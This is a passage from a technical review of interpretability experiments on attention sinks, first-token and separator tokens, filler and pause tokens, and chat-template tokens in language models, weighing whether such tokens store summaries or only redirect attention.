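| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Substituting the mean was harmless in all of these models, but substituting zero was catastrophic in some and almost harmless in others. Owen and colleagues found no property that reliably separates the two groups. A researcher who tried only zero might therefore conclude from Llama that the sink stores something vital, or from Phi-4 that it does nothing.

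Both experiments freeze a handful of channels and do not intervene on thousands of others. If a full stop in the middle of a text held a summary in those other channels, the experiments would not detect it.

### Replacing everything the first token adds

A more complete test is to replace the first token's entire contribution. 大橋, 木谷 and colleagues (2026), in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈* ("Interpreting Attention Sinks as Bias Terms"), call this static sink patching. Let $y_i$ be the output of an attention layer at position $i$, and let $u_i$ be the part of it that comes from the first token. They computed the average $\mu$ of $u_i$ for each layer over 100 texts, then changed the output on new texts to

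$$y_i' = y_i - u_i + \mu$$

For comparison, they also subtracted $u_i$ without adding $\mu$. With the change applied in every layer, perplexity rose by these amounts:

| Model | Original perplexity | Constant in its place | Contribution deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 |
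| Qwen3-8B | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 |

In Mistral and Llama 2, a constant accounts for nearly all of the first token's effect, but that constant is not negligible. In texts of 512 tokens, the first token's contribution was 20% to 50% as long as that of all the other tokens combined, in most layers of all five models. Even a short value vector can add up to a sizable contribution when many heads give it most of their attention. These sinks therefore do more than absorb attention, although what they add carries no information about the text.

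The results for the other three models are harder to explain. 大橋 and colleagues suggest that Pythia and Qwen2.5 have explicit bias terms in their attention layers, which could supply the constant part while the first token adds something that varies. But Qwen3 has no such terms, and it did worst with the constant.

Another possible reason is that Pythia and Qwen don't normally use a BOS token. Their first token is then an ordinary word, and its value vector differs between texts until the network overwrites its state. The results for Qwen3 fit this explanation well. Using a constant value vector in the first 30% of layers raised perplexity by 6.19, while using one in the middle or final layers didn't measurably raise it. Massive activations in this model don't appear until the seventh of 36 layers, so several early layers still process an ordinary word at the first position. Qwen2.5 fits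 less well, because a constant in its final layers raised perplexity by 1.31.

Static patching leaves every attention weight unchanged, so it tests what the sink adds but not the effect of the attention that the sink takes from other tokens. If a head uses the sink to reduce its own output, the sink would appear unimportant in this test even if the model depended on it.

### Removing the heads that rest on the BOS token

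If a head does nothing except attend to the BOS token, removing the whole head should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by their average attention to the BOS token on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero. They then tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to work through in writing:

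| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after removing 12.5% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.7% | 59.4% (12.5% of heads removed) | 39.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% | 69.0% (12.5% removed) | 86.1% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.1% | 71.1% (25% removed) | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 65.3% | 52.4% (25% removed) | 49.1% | 44.5% |

Attention to the BOS token was a better guide than the usual criteria to which heads can be removed with little loss in performance. Pruning Llama 3.1-8B by the same proportion reduced its MMLU score to 22.9% with a method based on the size of the weights, and to 34.4% with a method that also uses activations.

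Even so, the mathematics scores make it hard to call these heads redundant. Qwen3-4B lost about one point on MMLU but 54 points on GSM8K. Sok and colleagues measured attention at a single step, when the model was about to answer an exam question. A head that is inactive then may be active in the middle of a calculation, just as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is inactive until an apostrophe appears. Removing a head also removes the constant it adds while inactive. The study did not replace that constant, so the loss could come from removing either the constant or the head's activity during calculations.

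In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for video, audio and text, heads that give the sink similar amounts of attention can have opposite effects. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed one head at a time and tested whether the model reported sights or sounds that were not there. Removing a head that gave the sink 76% of its attention raised the score by 1.4%, while removing one that gave it 78% lowered the score by 3.9%. They conclude that the sink's value vector must have some function beyond absorbing attention. That may be true, but the second head's effect could also come from the other 22% of its attention, or from inputs where it attends less to the sink.

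### Sinks that label groups of tokens

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a use for sinks, called "catch, tag, release", that works even if the sink's own state never changes. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and its value vector adds the same tag to each of them. Later layers use the tag to distinguish the group from other tokens.

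Their theorem describes a two-layer transformer that averages the numbers after a separator. Take the sequence 5, 3, SEP, 2, 4, 6, for which the right answer is 4:

1. The model represents each number $x$ as the pair $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large. The second entry holds the tag.
2. Attention scores in the first layer are dot products. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 each have a score of $s$ for the separator and much lower scores for other numbers, so nearly all their attention goes to the separator.
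3. The separator adds $(0, s)$ to each of them, which turns them into roughly $(2, s-1)$, $(4, s-1)$ and $(6, s-1)$. The mask prevents 5 and 3 from attending to the separator. They attend only to numbers, and their second entry becomes 0.
4. In the second layer, the last token's attention score for each token grows with that token's tag. It attends equally to 2, 4 and 6 and outputs their average.

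The separator's vector is the same in every sequence here, so it can't store the numbers. Instead, the model carries the information by which tokens receive that vector. A structural token could therefore pass every test for a constant state and still control how the model groups text.

The theorem shows that tagging is sufficient for this task but doesn't show that a model must use it. The direct evidence from a real model is fairly limited. In one early head of Phi-3 Medium, two sinks each drew attention from a run of later tokens, and the tokens formed matching clusters in the head's output and again in layer 17. But the two runs also occupied different parts of the text, so position or content might explain the later clusters. Zhang and colleagues add that compression methods which destroy some sinks also reduce a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Those methods change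 much else in the network, so the loss of sinks may not be the cause.

This account is compatible with the causal mask because it concerns sinks in the middle of a text. Zhang and colleagues accept that the first token probably acts as a bias or lets heads switch off. In principle, the first token could also tag text if a head attended to it from some positions and not others. Static patching would erase such tags because it adds the same vector at every position, but it made little difference in Mistral and Llama 2. These studies don't include a comparable test for separators, where tagging is more plausible.

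### Global information at the first token

Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value vector as a "global signal", in the sense that nearly every token receives it. It doesn't describe the whole input. It's the same kind of shared bias seen with static patching in Mistral.

One of their own tests confirms this. They lifted the causal mask for the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni so that it could attend to the video, audio and text after it, from the layer where the sink first appears until just before the end of the network. The sink's outputs hardly changed, and accuracy rose from 70.91% to 71.08% on one benchmark and from 55.38% to 55.47% on another.

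In another test, Yoo and colleagues set the largest component of the sink's key to zero. This removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on a video benchmark from 54.1% to 48.6% in one model and from 51.7% to 37.8% in another. They take this to mean that the key contains meaningful information. But accuracy would also fall if the key only attracted attention, because removing the component forces that attention onto other tokens.

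*BOS Summary* also lifts the mask for the first token, but only in one layer and only while the model reads the prompt. Before the change, the first token's state was nearly identical for all inputs, as expected under the mask. Afterward, the state could be used to identify the right one of 500 inputs in up to 68% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Compared with the same prompt and an ordinary mask, the change raised average accuracy on four image benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 points across four models. On four text benchmarks, Llama 3.1-8B improved from 56.2% to 60.9%.

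These gains suggest that later tokens can use information placed at the first position, but they are not evidence that ordinary models do so. The researchers also chose the best layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, which they excluded from the final scores.

Making the first token informative also weakened it as a sink. Its share of attention fell by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL, so some of the improvement may come from attention that returned to the prompt. We would expect this weakening from the circuit behind the sink, because the first token's output is diluted once it attends to other tokens. The circuit may also explain why Yoo and colleagues saw so little change. They lifted the mask only after the massive activations had formed, and by then normalization hides most of what a token adds to its state.

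Shi and colleagues also report better results on several tasks after making the sink token's hidden state less rigid. Training may produce a constant first token even if that isn't the best use of the position.

Image tokens offer a fairer test of whether sinks store information, because they can attend to earlier parts of the image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. When the researchers gave that key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. When they moved the keys of existing image sinks away from that direction, the attention returned to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points in four models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Pixtral families, so these image sinks carried almost nothing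 that the models needed.

In Gemma 4's sliding-window layers, by contrast, image tokens replace the text sink when it is outside the window. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and contribute most of the attention output in those layers, so the model does use their content.

### Register tokens and pause tokens

Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any token can collect information from the whole image. Darcet and colleagues added blank learned tokens called registers to these models and suggested that they gather global information about the image. Sun and colleagues (2024) found instead that registers learn values that don't depend on the image, and they interpret them as fixed biases, like massive activations in language models. If so, a token can act as a constant even when it could store a summary. But a register with large constant values could still carry weaker,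 image-dependent information in other channels, so both descriptions could be partly right.

Pause tokens are blank learned tokens that give a language model more positions to process before it answers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Goyal and colleagues found improvements on a range of benchmarks when the model was trained with pause tokens from pre-training on, but mixed results when the tokens were introduced only in fine-tuning. The learned token that Xiao and colleagues put before each text barely lowered perplexity. A token before the text can't compute anything about it, so we would expect this difference if pause tokens provide extra computation. However, the two experiments used different models and measures, and better benchmark scores don't show what happens at the added positions.

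### Filler tokens in large models

Filler tokens are ordinary tokens with no relevant content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites early tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. Small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for that purpose.

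Later models benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked models to answer mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning, and put a count from 1 to 100 or 300 after each problem. Brauer and colleagues used dots, numbers or letters as filler with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks was to recall a numerical fact and add a number to it, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.

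| Model | Task | No filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Easy competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy competition problems | 46.1% | 53.3% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |
| GPT-5.2 | Easy competition problems | 27.0% | 29.1% | Greenblatt |
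| GPT-4.1 | Easy competition problems | 20.2% | 20.8% | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | One fact plus a number | 54% | 72% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Sum of two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Sum of two facts | 27.3% | 35.6% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |

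The effect of filler tokens depends on the model and the task, and filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse at arithmetic. Very long filler tends to help less. The type of filler also matters somewhat. DeepSeek V3 scored about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones.

Filler improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy only when the tokens were present, so the different prompt wording alone does not explain the gain. In reply to a reader's question, Greenblatt told the model that filler would follow and then left it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, close to the baseline without filler. When the filler was present but the prompt called it a distraction, accuracy was 51.1%, the same as with the usual description.

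Filler tokens might still have a useful effect that doesn't depend on the question, for example by giving attention heads a better place to put attention they don't need elsewhere. If so, they should help whether they come before or after the question. Brauer and colleagues found no gain on their tasks when the filler came first, where the mask prevents it from depending on the question.

They then took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values of 100 filler dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. If the dots had contributed only a constant, it would have been the same in both runs and the swap would have had no effect.

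The same swap worked for systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value rather than recall it. The other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, although the model gave it in only 6.4% of cases. More often, the swap made the model's answer wrong without producing the other question's answer.

These dots attended to the question, and their hidden states contained results derived from it. On an attention map, though, they might look like a sink. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gave the question 15.8% of its attention without filler and only 3% to 4% with filler, while 100 dots received 18%.

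Brauer and colleagues read these states with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which words that state makes most likely. When the model had to add two facts, the first appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. Neither the facts nor the sum is in the prompt, so the hidden states at the dots contain more than a copy of earlier text.

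To check that the location mattered, they swapped only the 12 filler positions where the first fact was often readable. This had 93% of the effect of swapping all the filler. Swapping the other 41 positions had about a sixth of the effect.

This extra computation is mostly parallel. Each dot passes through all of the model's layers, but at any layer it can use only what earlier layers have produced, so adding dots doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps. In the equation task, intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers with or without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a longer chain of steps, because each written result becomes the input for another pass through the network.

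A chat template also puts tokens between the question and the answer, including an end-of-turn token and the header of the assistant's message. Greenblatt notes that even the prompts without filler contained a few of these tokens. Because of their position, the model could use them in the same way as the dots, but most of the gains here came from 50 or more tokens.

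## Masking separators, punctuation and prompt labels

Under the summary account, a full stop, a newline or a label such as "Answer:" stores a summary of the text before it, which later tokens can attend to. Under the redirection account, the separator's own state matters little, but its presence changes how much attention other tokens get. Removing a separator should hurt performance under either account. Keeping the separator but masking its attention to earlier text should hurt only if it stores a summary.

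Much of the evidence comes from prompts with worked examples, from which a model can pick up a task without training. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the label words in these prompts, such as "Business" after a news article, act as anchors that collect information from the examples. In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson, and separately Todd and colleagues, copied the hidden states of a prompt's final tokens into a run without examples, and the model did about as well as if it had seen the examples. These states, known as task vectors or function vectors, show that a token at the end of a template can carry a description of the task. Tikhonov and colleagues found in 2025 that complex tasks often need several such vectors.

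*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended this work from label words and final tokens to all the tokens in the examples.

### Hiding tokens from the test example

The main experiments used six classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic. Each prompt contained an instruction, four solved examples and a test example. The researchers divided the tokens of the solved examples into content words, stopwords (punctuation and conjunctions) and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:".

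In the first design, the model processes the whole prompt normally, so every token can attend to all the text before it. The researchers then choose which of the resulting hidden states the test example may attend to. This table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a prompt that has no examples:

| Model | No examples | Only content visible | Only stopwords visible | Only template tokens visible | Everything visible |
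|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0% | +1.9 | +23.4 | +31.3 | 70.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3% | −14.1 | +9.6 | +18.1 | 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5% | −10.0 | +18.4 | +19.7 | 80.2% |

Llama 2 7B therefore came within about three points of its full accuracy when it could not attend to any content words in the examples, even though content words far outnumber the other two groups.

However, the answer labels, which also come after the content, stayed visible throughout. They could have stored some of that content, so part of the gain over the prompt without examples may come from them. The comparison between token groups is fairer, since the labels were visible in each case. The effect of newlines is harder to assess because they belonged to both the stopwords and the template, and Bai and colleagues hid them whenever they hid either group.

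The content-only scores also suggest that some of the errors were in the format of the answer. Llama 2 7B got 0.9% of the news topics right with only content visible. Guessing among the four topics would give about 25%, so the model must mostly have written something that wasn't one of them. Template tokens may have helped partly by showing that a category name should come next, which doesn't require summarizing the articles.

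Hiding one group at a time seems to give even stronger results, but they look less reliable. Hiding the template tokens lowered average accuracy by 32.8 points in Llama 2 7B, 33.5 in Llama 2 13B and 22.8 in Mistral, while hiding the content lowered it by at most 3.8. In OpenLlama 3B, the mask for template tokens may have hidden the stopwords too, because the scores match the content-only scores exactly on all six tasks. Visible stopwords would probably have changed the scores, since on their own they had raised this model's accuracy on one of the tasks from 5.4% to 52.4%.

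Results from Gemma 3 4B, a newer model, support this suspicion. On three of the tasks, it averaged 18.0% with only content visible, 80.4% with only stopwords and 85.6% with only template tokens. With everything visible except the template tokens, it still reached 81.4%. Punctuation and template tokens could largely replace each other in this model.

### Deleting the tokens

The second design removes tokens from the prompt before the model reads it. If the content words are deleted, the template tokens and stopwords are still there for the test example to attend to, but they have had no content to collect. Comparing this with merely hiding the content is the closest that the study comes to separating the two accounts:

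| Model | Content hidden from the test example | Content deleted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 57.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 7B | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 13B | 70.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama 33B | 80.1% | 70.4% |

The test example can't attend to content words in either case, so competition for its attention doesn't easily explain the gap of 5.5 to 17.9 points. The summary account does, because the remaining tokens can pass on information from the content words only if those words were there for them to attend to. The labels could have passed on some of this information, however, as Wang and colleagues' account would predict.

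Deletion also leaves an odd text, with a string of punctuation marks in place of an article. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) tested the role of small words such as "the" on a grammar benchmark. Deleting them did more harm than blocking all attention to and from them, although the model couldn't use the words' content in either case. The study concludes that the words' positions also help the model. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the broken text rather than from a missing summary.

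When Bai and colleagues deleted the template tokens instead, accuracy fell to 0% in every model and task. This drop is weak evidence about storage, because they had also removed the template from the test example, which left the model without a cue to answer. Once they restored the last token of the prompt, accuracy returned to its original level.

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports a less extreme case. Removing stopwords, articles and commas lowered scores on MMLU and on BABILong, a test with long texts, even when the removed tokens were irrelevant to the question. Either account could explain the lower scores, but so could the fact that removing these tokens makes the text unnatural.

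### Replacing the words in the template

A token that only collects information could in principle be any string. Bai and colleagues tested this by exchanging "Article" and "Answer", or by replacing both with random letters. The random strings were either the same in every example or different each time:

| Model | Normal template | Words exchanged | Same random strings | Different random strings |
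|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 64.2% |

Repeating the same marker across examples helped in every model. Repetition lets attention heads match the marker in the test example with those in the solved examples, which should help whether the markers hold summaries or only show where each answer begins.

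The meaning of the words also mattered, especially in Llama 7B. Swapping the two labels lowered this model's score by 25 points, even though it left markers in the same places with the same content before them. The model evidently uses the labels as cues to what should follow them, so they act partly as control signals, in addition to anything they store.

### Keeping only the separators

If separators store information about the text before them, a model should be able to discard the other tokens in a long text. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by letting each token attend only to the first few tokens, all earlier separators and the $n$ nearest tokens. It removes all other tokens from the KV cache. The separators are nine common marks, including full stops, commas and newlines.

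They first applied this mask to Llama 3 8B Instruct without any further training. All the reduced versions below also keep the first three tokens:

| What later tokens can attend to | Cache used on GSM8K | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Separators and the nearest 256 tokens | 47% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| Every fourth token and the nearest 256 | 49% | 72.7% | 62.9% |
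| The nearest 380 tokens | 48% | about 71% | 63.4% |
| The nearest 256 tokens | 26% | about 69% | 62.1% |

Any token can collect information from the text before it, but at a similar cache size, keeping separators scored 4.5 points higher on the mathematics problems than keeping every fourth token. The choice of separators also mattered. The score was 76.7% with four types instead of nine, and it fell to 70.7% with only two.

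These results show that separators are worth keeping, but not that each one summarizes its segment. The prompts contained eight solved mathematics problems or five exam questions before the question being scored. That last question probably fit within the nearest 256 tokens, so the model could still attend to all of it. The separators only had to preserve what the model needed from the examples, which might be little more than their layout. Keeping every fourth token would destroy most of that layout.

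Keeping separators also had only a small advantage over methods that keep the tokens that draw the most attention. At about the same cache size, H2O scored 76.3% on GSM8K and SnapKV scored 76.5%. The gap was wider with a stricter method of extracting answers, where H2O scored 75.1%, SnapKV 73.6% and separators 77.2%.

A stricter test hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. Chen and colleagues report that their method usually found the sentence even though its words had left the cache, and that StreamingLLM could not. But in the Llama test, the first two and last two layers kept full attention and could still attend to the words directly. The version tested on a small Pythia model also kept full attention in its first and last layers. The result would be much stronger evidence that separators summarize the text before them if every layer had used the mask.

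Chen and colleagues argue that the method works because separators are so common that other tokens learn to attend to them strongly, and that tokens with strong mutual attention take in more information from each other. In a causal model, though, a comma gains no information when later words attend to it. To summarize its segment, it has to attend to the words before it, which BERT's separators mostly did not do.

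### Training a model to use separators

Training with the mask provides a different kind of evidence, because it rewards the model for putting useful information into its separators. Chen and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch on 300 billion tokens, with a mask that let it get information from distant text only through the first tokens and the separators.

With the nearest 128 tokens visible, this model correctly predicted the last word of a passage in 33.2% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the standard model, and used 32% of the cache. With the nearest 64 visible, it scored 29.0%, compared with 26.7% for a version without access to distant separators. The method reached the same training loss as the standard model with 28% less computation.

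Existing models adapted to the mask quickly. After 200 steps of fine-tuning with it, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 77.6% on GSM8K, compared with 77.3% for the original model with full attention. The base model needed 500 steps and rose from 54.4% to 56.0%. The original models had no such fine-tuning, so the small gains may come from the fine-tuning rather than the separators.

A model trained with the mask shows that separators can store summaries when information has no other route. The tests without training are more relevant to whether ordinary models use separators this way. The instruct model scored 77.2% before any fine-tuning, so it needed little from distant content words on this benchmark, but we can't tell from this score how much it would have lost on a task that depended on them.

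Later compression methods rely less on the separators alone. *SemantiCache* (2026) uses separators to divide the cache into chunks and keeps their keys and values unchanged, but it merges similar tokens within each chunk instead of discarding those tokens. *DynSplit-KV* (2026) argues that fixed lists of separators are too rigid and scores each separator by how later tokens attend to it. If these refinements help, full stops probably don't always hold good summaries of their sentences.

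### Swapping the state of a full stop

The most direct test of the summary account is to replace the model's representation of a separator and see whether its answers about the earlier text change. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, using short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 24-layer DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown.

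Researchers first set hidden states to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, accuracy collapsed when only the states of the full stops and the question mark were zero, and stayed high when all the other states were zero, so these tokens were both necessary and sufficient for high accuracy. The same was true of one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the question mark is the last token of the prompt. If the model produces its answer there, that position's state must be sufficient in the last layers, whatever token occupies it. The separate results for GPT-2 fit this explanation. The question mark alone was sufficient in the last five layers, while the full stops were necessary only in the first five and were not sufficient there. Zeroing is also a harsh intervention, particularly for a full stop that acts as an attention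 sink.

The swaps avoid both problems. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the state of the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the swapped-in fact was just above 20% in the early layers, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. The swap had little effect in Gemma at any layer.

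Swapping the sentence's words while leaving the full stop alone had a strong effect in the early layers, but the effect had mostly gone by layer 4. Together, the two swaps suggest that GPT-2 and DeepSeek move information from a sentence to its full stop in the first few layers. This is good evidence for the summary account in those two models, since a token that only redirected attention could not introduce a fact about Ben. But DeepSeek's full stop had this effect at just one layer, so the model may move the fact to other tokens soon after it reaches the full stop.

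Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma's longer context window or its training by distillation could explain the difference between models, but they didn't test either idea. Gemma may also spread the fact over several tokens, in which case swapping one full stop would not reveal it. Neither these experiments nor the masking tests cover a model with gated attention or a learned sink.

### One character between examples

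*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* changes only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B-instruct and 29 for Gemma-2-9B-instruct. Among larger models, Llama-3.1-70B-instruct varied by 16 points on MMLU and by 40 on a test of common sense, and GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" between examples and 33% with a question mark.

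Some of GPT-4o's range could reflect how it phrased its answers, because the researchers had to extract each answer from generated text and the standard extraction rule had failed. The open models' scores on ARC-challenge, a set of science questions, varied much less, by 2 to 10 points. Sensitivity to the separator is common, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data varied by only about one point on MMLU.

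The study attributes the effect to redirected attention, because newlines raised attention to the correct key by 25% in its dictionary task. Accuracy on that task ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. However, the attention scores come from feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes, so they measure influence on the output rather than softmax attention weights. A model that finds the right entry more often will depend more on the right key, so the increase is partly the same improvement in accuracy, measured another way.

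When the prompt began by stating which character separated the examples, average MMLU accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-instruct, and accuracy on the common-sense test rose from 52.2% to 77.8% for Llama-3.1-70B-instruct. The added sentence contains no information about the content of the examples, so it probably helps the model recognize where each one ends. The model would need to do this both to direct its attention and to store a summary in the right place.

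### Adding a marker after each sentence

*Think in Sentences* puts a marker, usually the plain string "seg" in angle brackets, after every sentence of the prompt. The solved examples contain it too, so the model also writes it in its own reasoning. *Think in Sentences* reports these scores on GSM8K and on DROP, a reading-comprehension test:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K with markers | DROP | DROP with markers |
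|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 73.9% | 81.7% | 38.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.5% | 78.0% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.1% | 92.0% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0% | 95.3% | 75.1% | 79.1% |

Added markers give the model more positions to compute at. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers also inserted the same number of markers at random places, which helped a little, but much less than placing them between sentences. Markers at fixed intervals worked best every 32 to 64 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence, and made results worse every four or eight tokens. The extra positions therefore explain only part of the gain, although a marker in the middle of a sentence may also disrupt the model's processing and hide some of their benefit.

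Extra computation looks more important after fine-tuning. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B with sentence markers and another with ten pause tokens, and compared both with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning | GSM8K | DROP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| Pause tokens | 75.4% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Sentence markers | 74.9% | 54.3% | 60.1% |

Pause tokens did slightly better on the first two tests, although they don't mark any boundary. On MMLU, sentence markers helped only when the model wrote out its reasoning. When answers were read directly from the model's probabilities, the model trained with markers scored 0.7 points lower than the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

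The markers attract a lot of attention and are placed where they could hold a summary of each sentence. But the experiments vary only the markers' position and appearance, not the contents of their hidden states, so they don't directly test whether the markers store summaries. The researchers name causal analysis as a next step.

### Line breaks in long lists of numbers

In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the usual separator with a newline after every 16th number in lists of up to 512 numbers. This leaves the token count unchanged, so extra positions can't explain the results. Average accuracy across nine models and ten tasks rose from 51.6% to 69.9%. GPT-4.1 improved from 61.0% to 82.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.9% to 79.1%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got worse, and gains appeared only from 4 billion parameters up.

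They again explain this as redirection. Newlines receive more attention than commas, and since attention weights must sum to one, numbers on earlier lines receive less. The model can then focus on the current line. They present this as a theorem, and their measurements show less attention across lines.

The softmax argument doesn't explain the focus, however. Let $Z$ be the softmax denominator with a comma in place, and suppose the newline raises that token's score from $s$ to $s'$. If nothing else changes, the weight of every other token $j$ is multiplied by

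$$\frac{a'_{ij}}{a_{ij}} = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{s'} - e^{s}}$$

This factor is below one but the same for every $j$. If 100 numbers all score 0 and a separator's score rises from 0 to 5, each number's weight falls from 0.0099 to 0.0040, whether the number is on the current line or a distant one. A sink therefore cannot by itself make a head attend more to nearby numbers than to distant ones. The newlines must also change the queries and keys of the numbers around them.

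Accuracy at finding the position of the last 1 in a list of zeros and ones rose from 38.8% to 86.6%, and accuracy at counting the ones rose from 42.7% to 76.7%. Newlines may also have helped by letting the model work through the list line by line, which makes both tasks easier. A newline's hidden state could still summarize its line by storing the number of ones. Copying the state of a newline from a line with five ones to a line with three would test this. If the model's total rose by two, the newline would be holding the count.

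## Removing and patching chat-template tokens

The template tokens between a user's request and the model's reply, such as the end-of-turn token and the assistant header, would be a good place to store a summary of the request or a decision about it, such as whether to refuse. Template tokens also get most of their training when a base model is turned into a chat model, so researchers can compare them before and after that training.

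### Features that chat training adds

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used a crosscoder, which describes each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature might stand for a joke or a request for a summary. Both models share the dictionary, so feature $j$ has one activation $f_j(x)$ for a text $x$, but each model has its own vector for that feature:

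$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature helps to describe only the chat model, its base vector should shrink to almost nothing. Minder and colleagues measure this by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

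The value is 0.5 when the chat and base vectors have equal lengths, and 0.975 when the chat vector has length 2 and the base vector has length 0.1. The researchers call a feature chat-only if its value is at least 0.9.

Earlier crosscoders penalized long vectors during training, which could push a base vector to zero even when the base model had the feature. Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token. Most of the chat-only features then passed a separate test of whether the base model lacked them.

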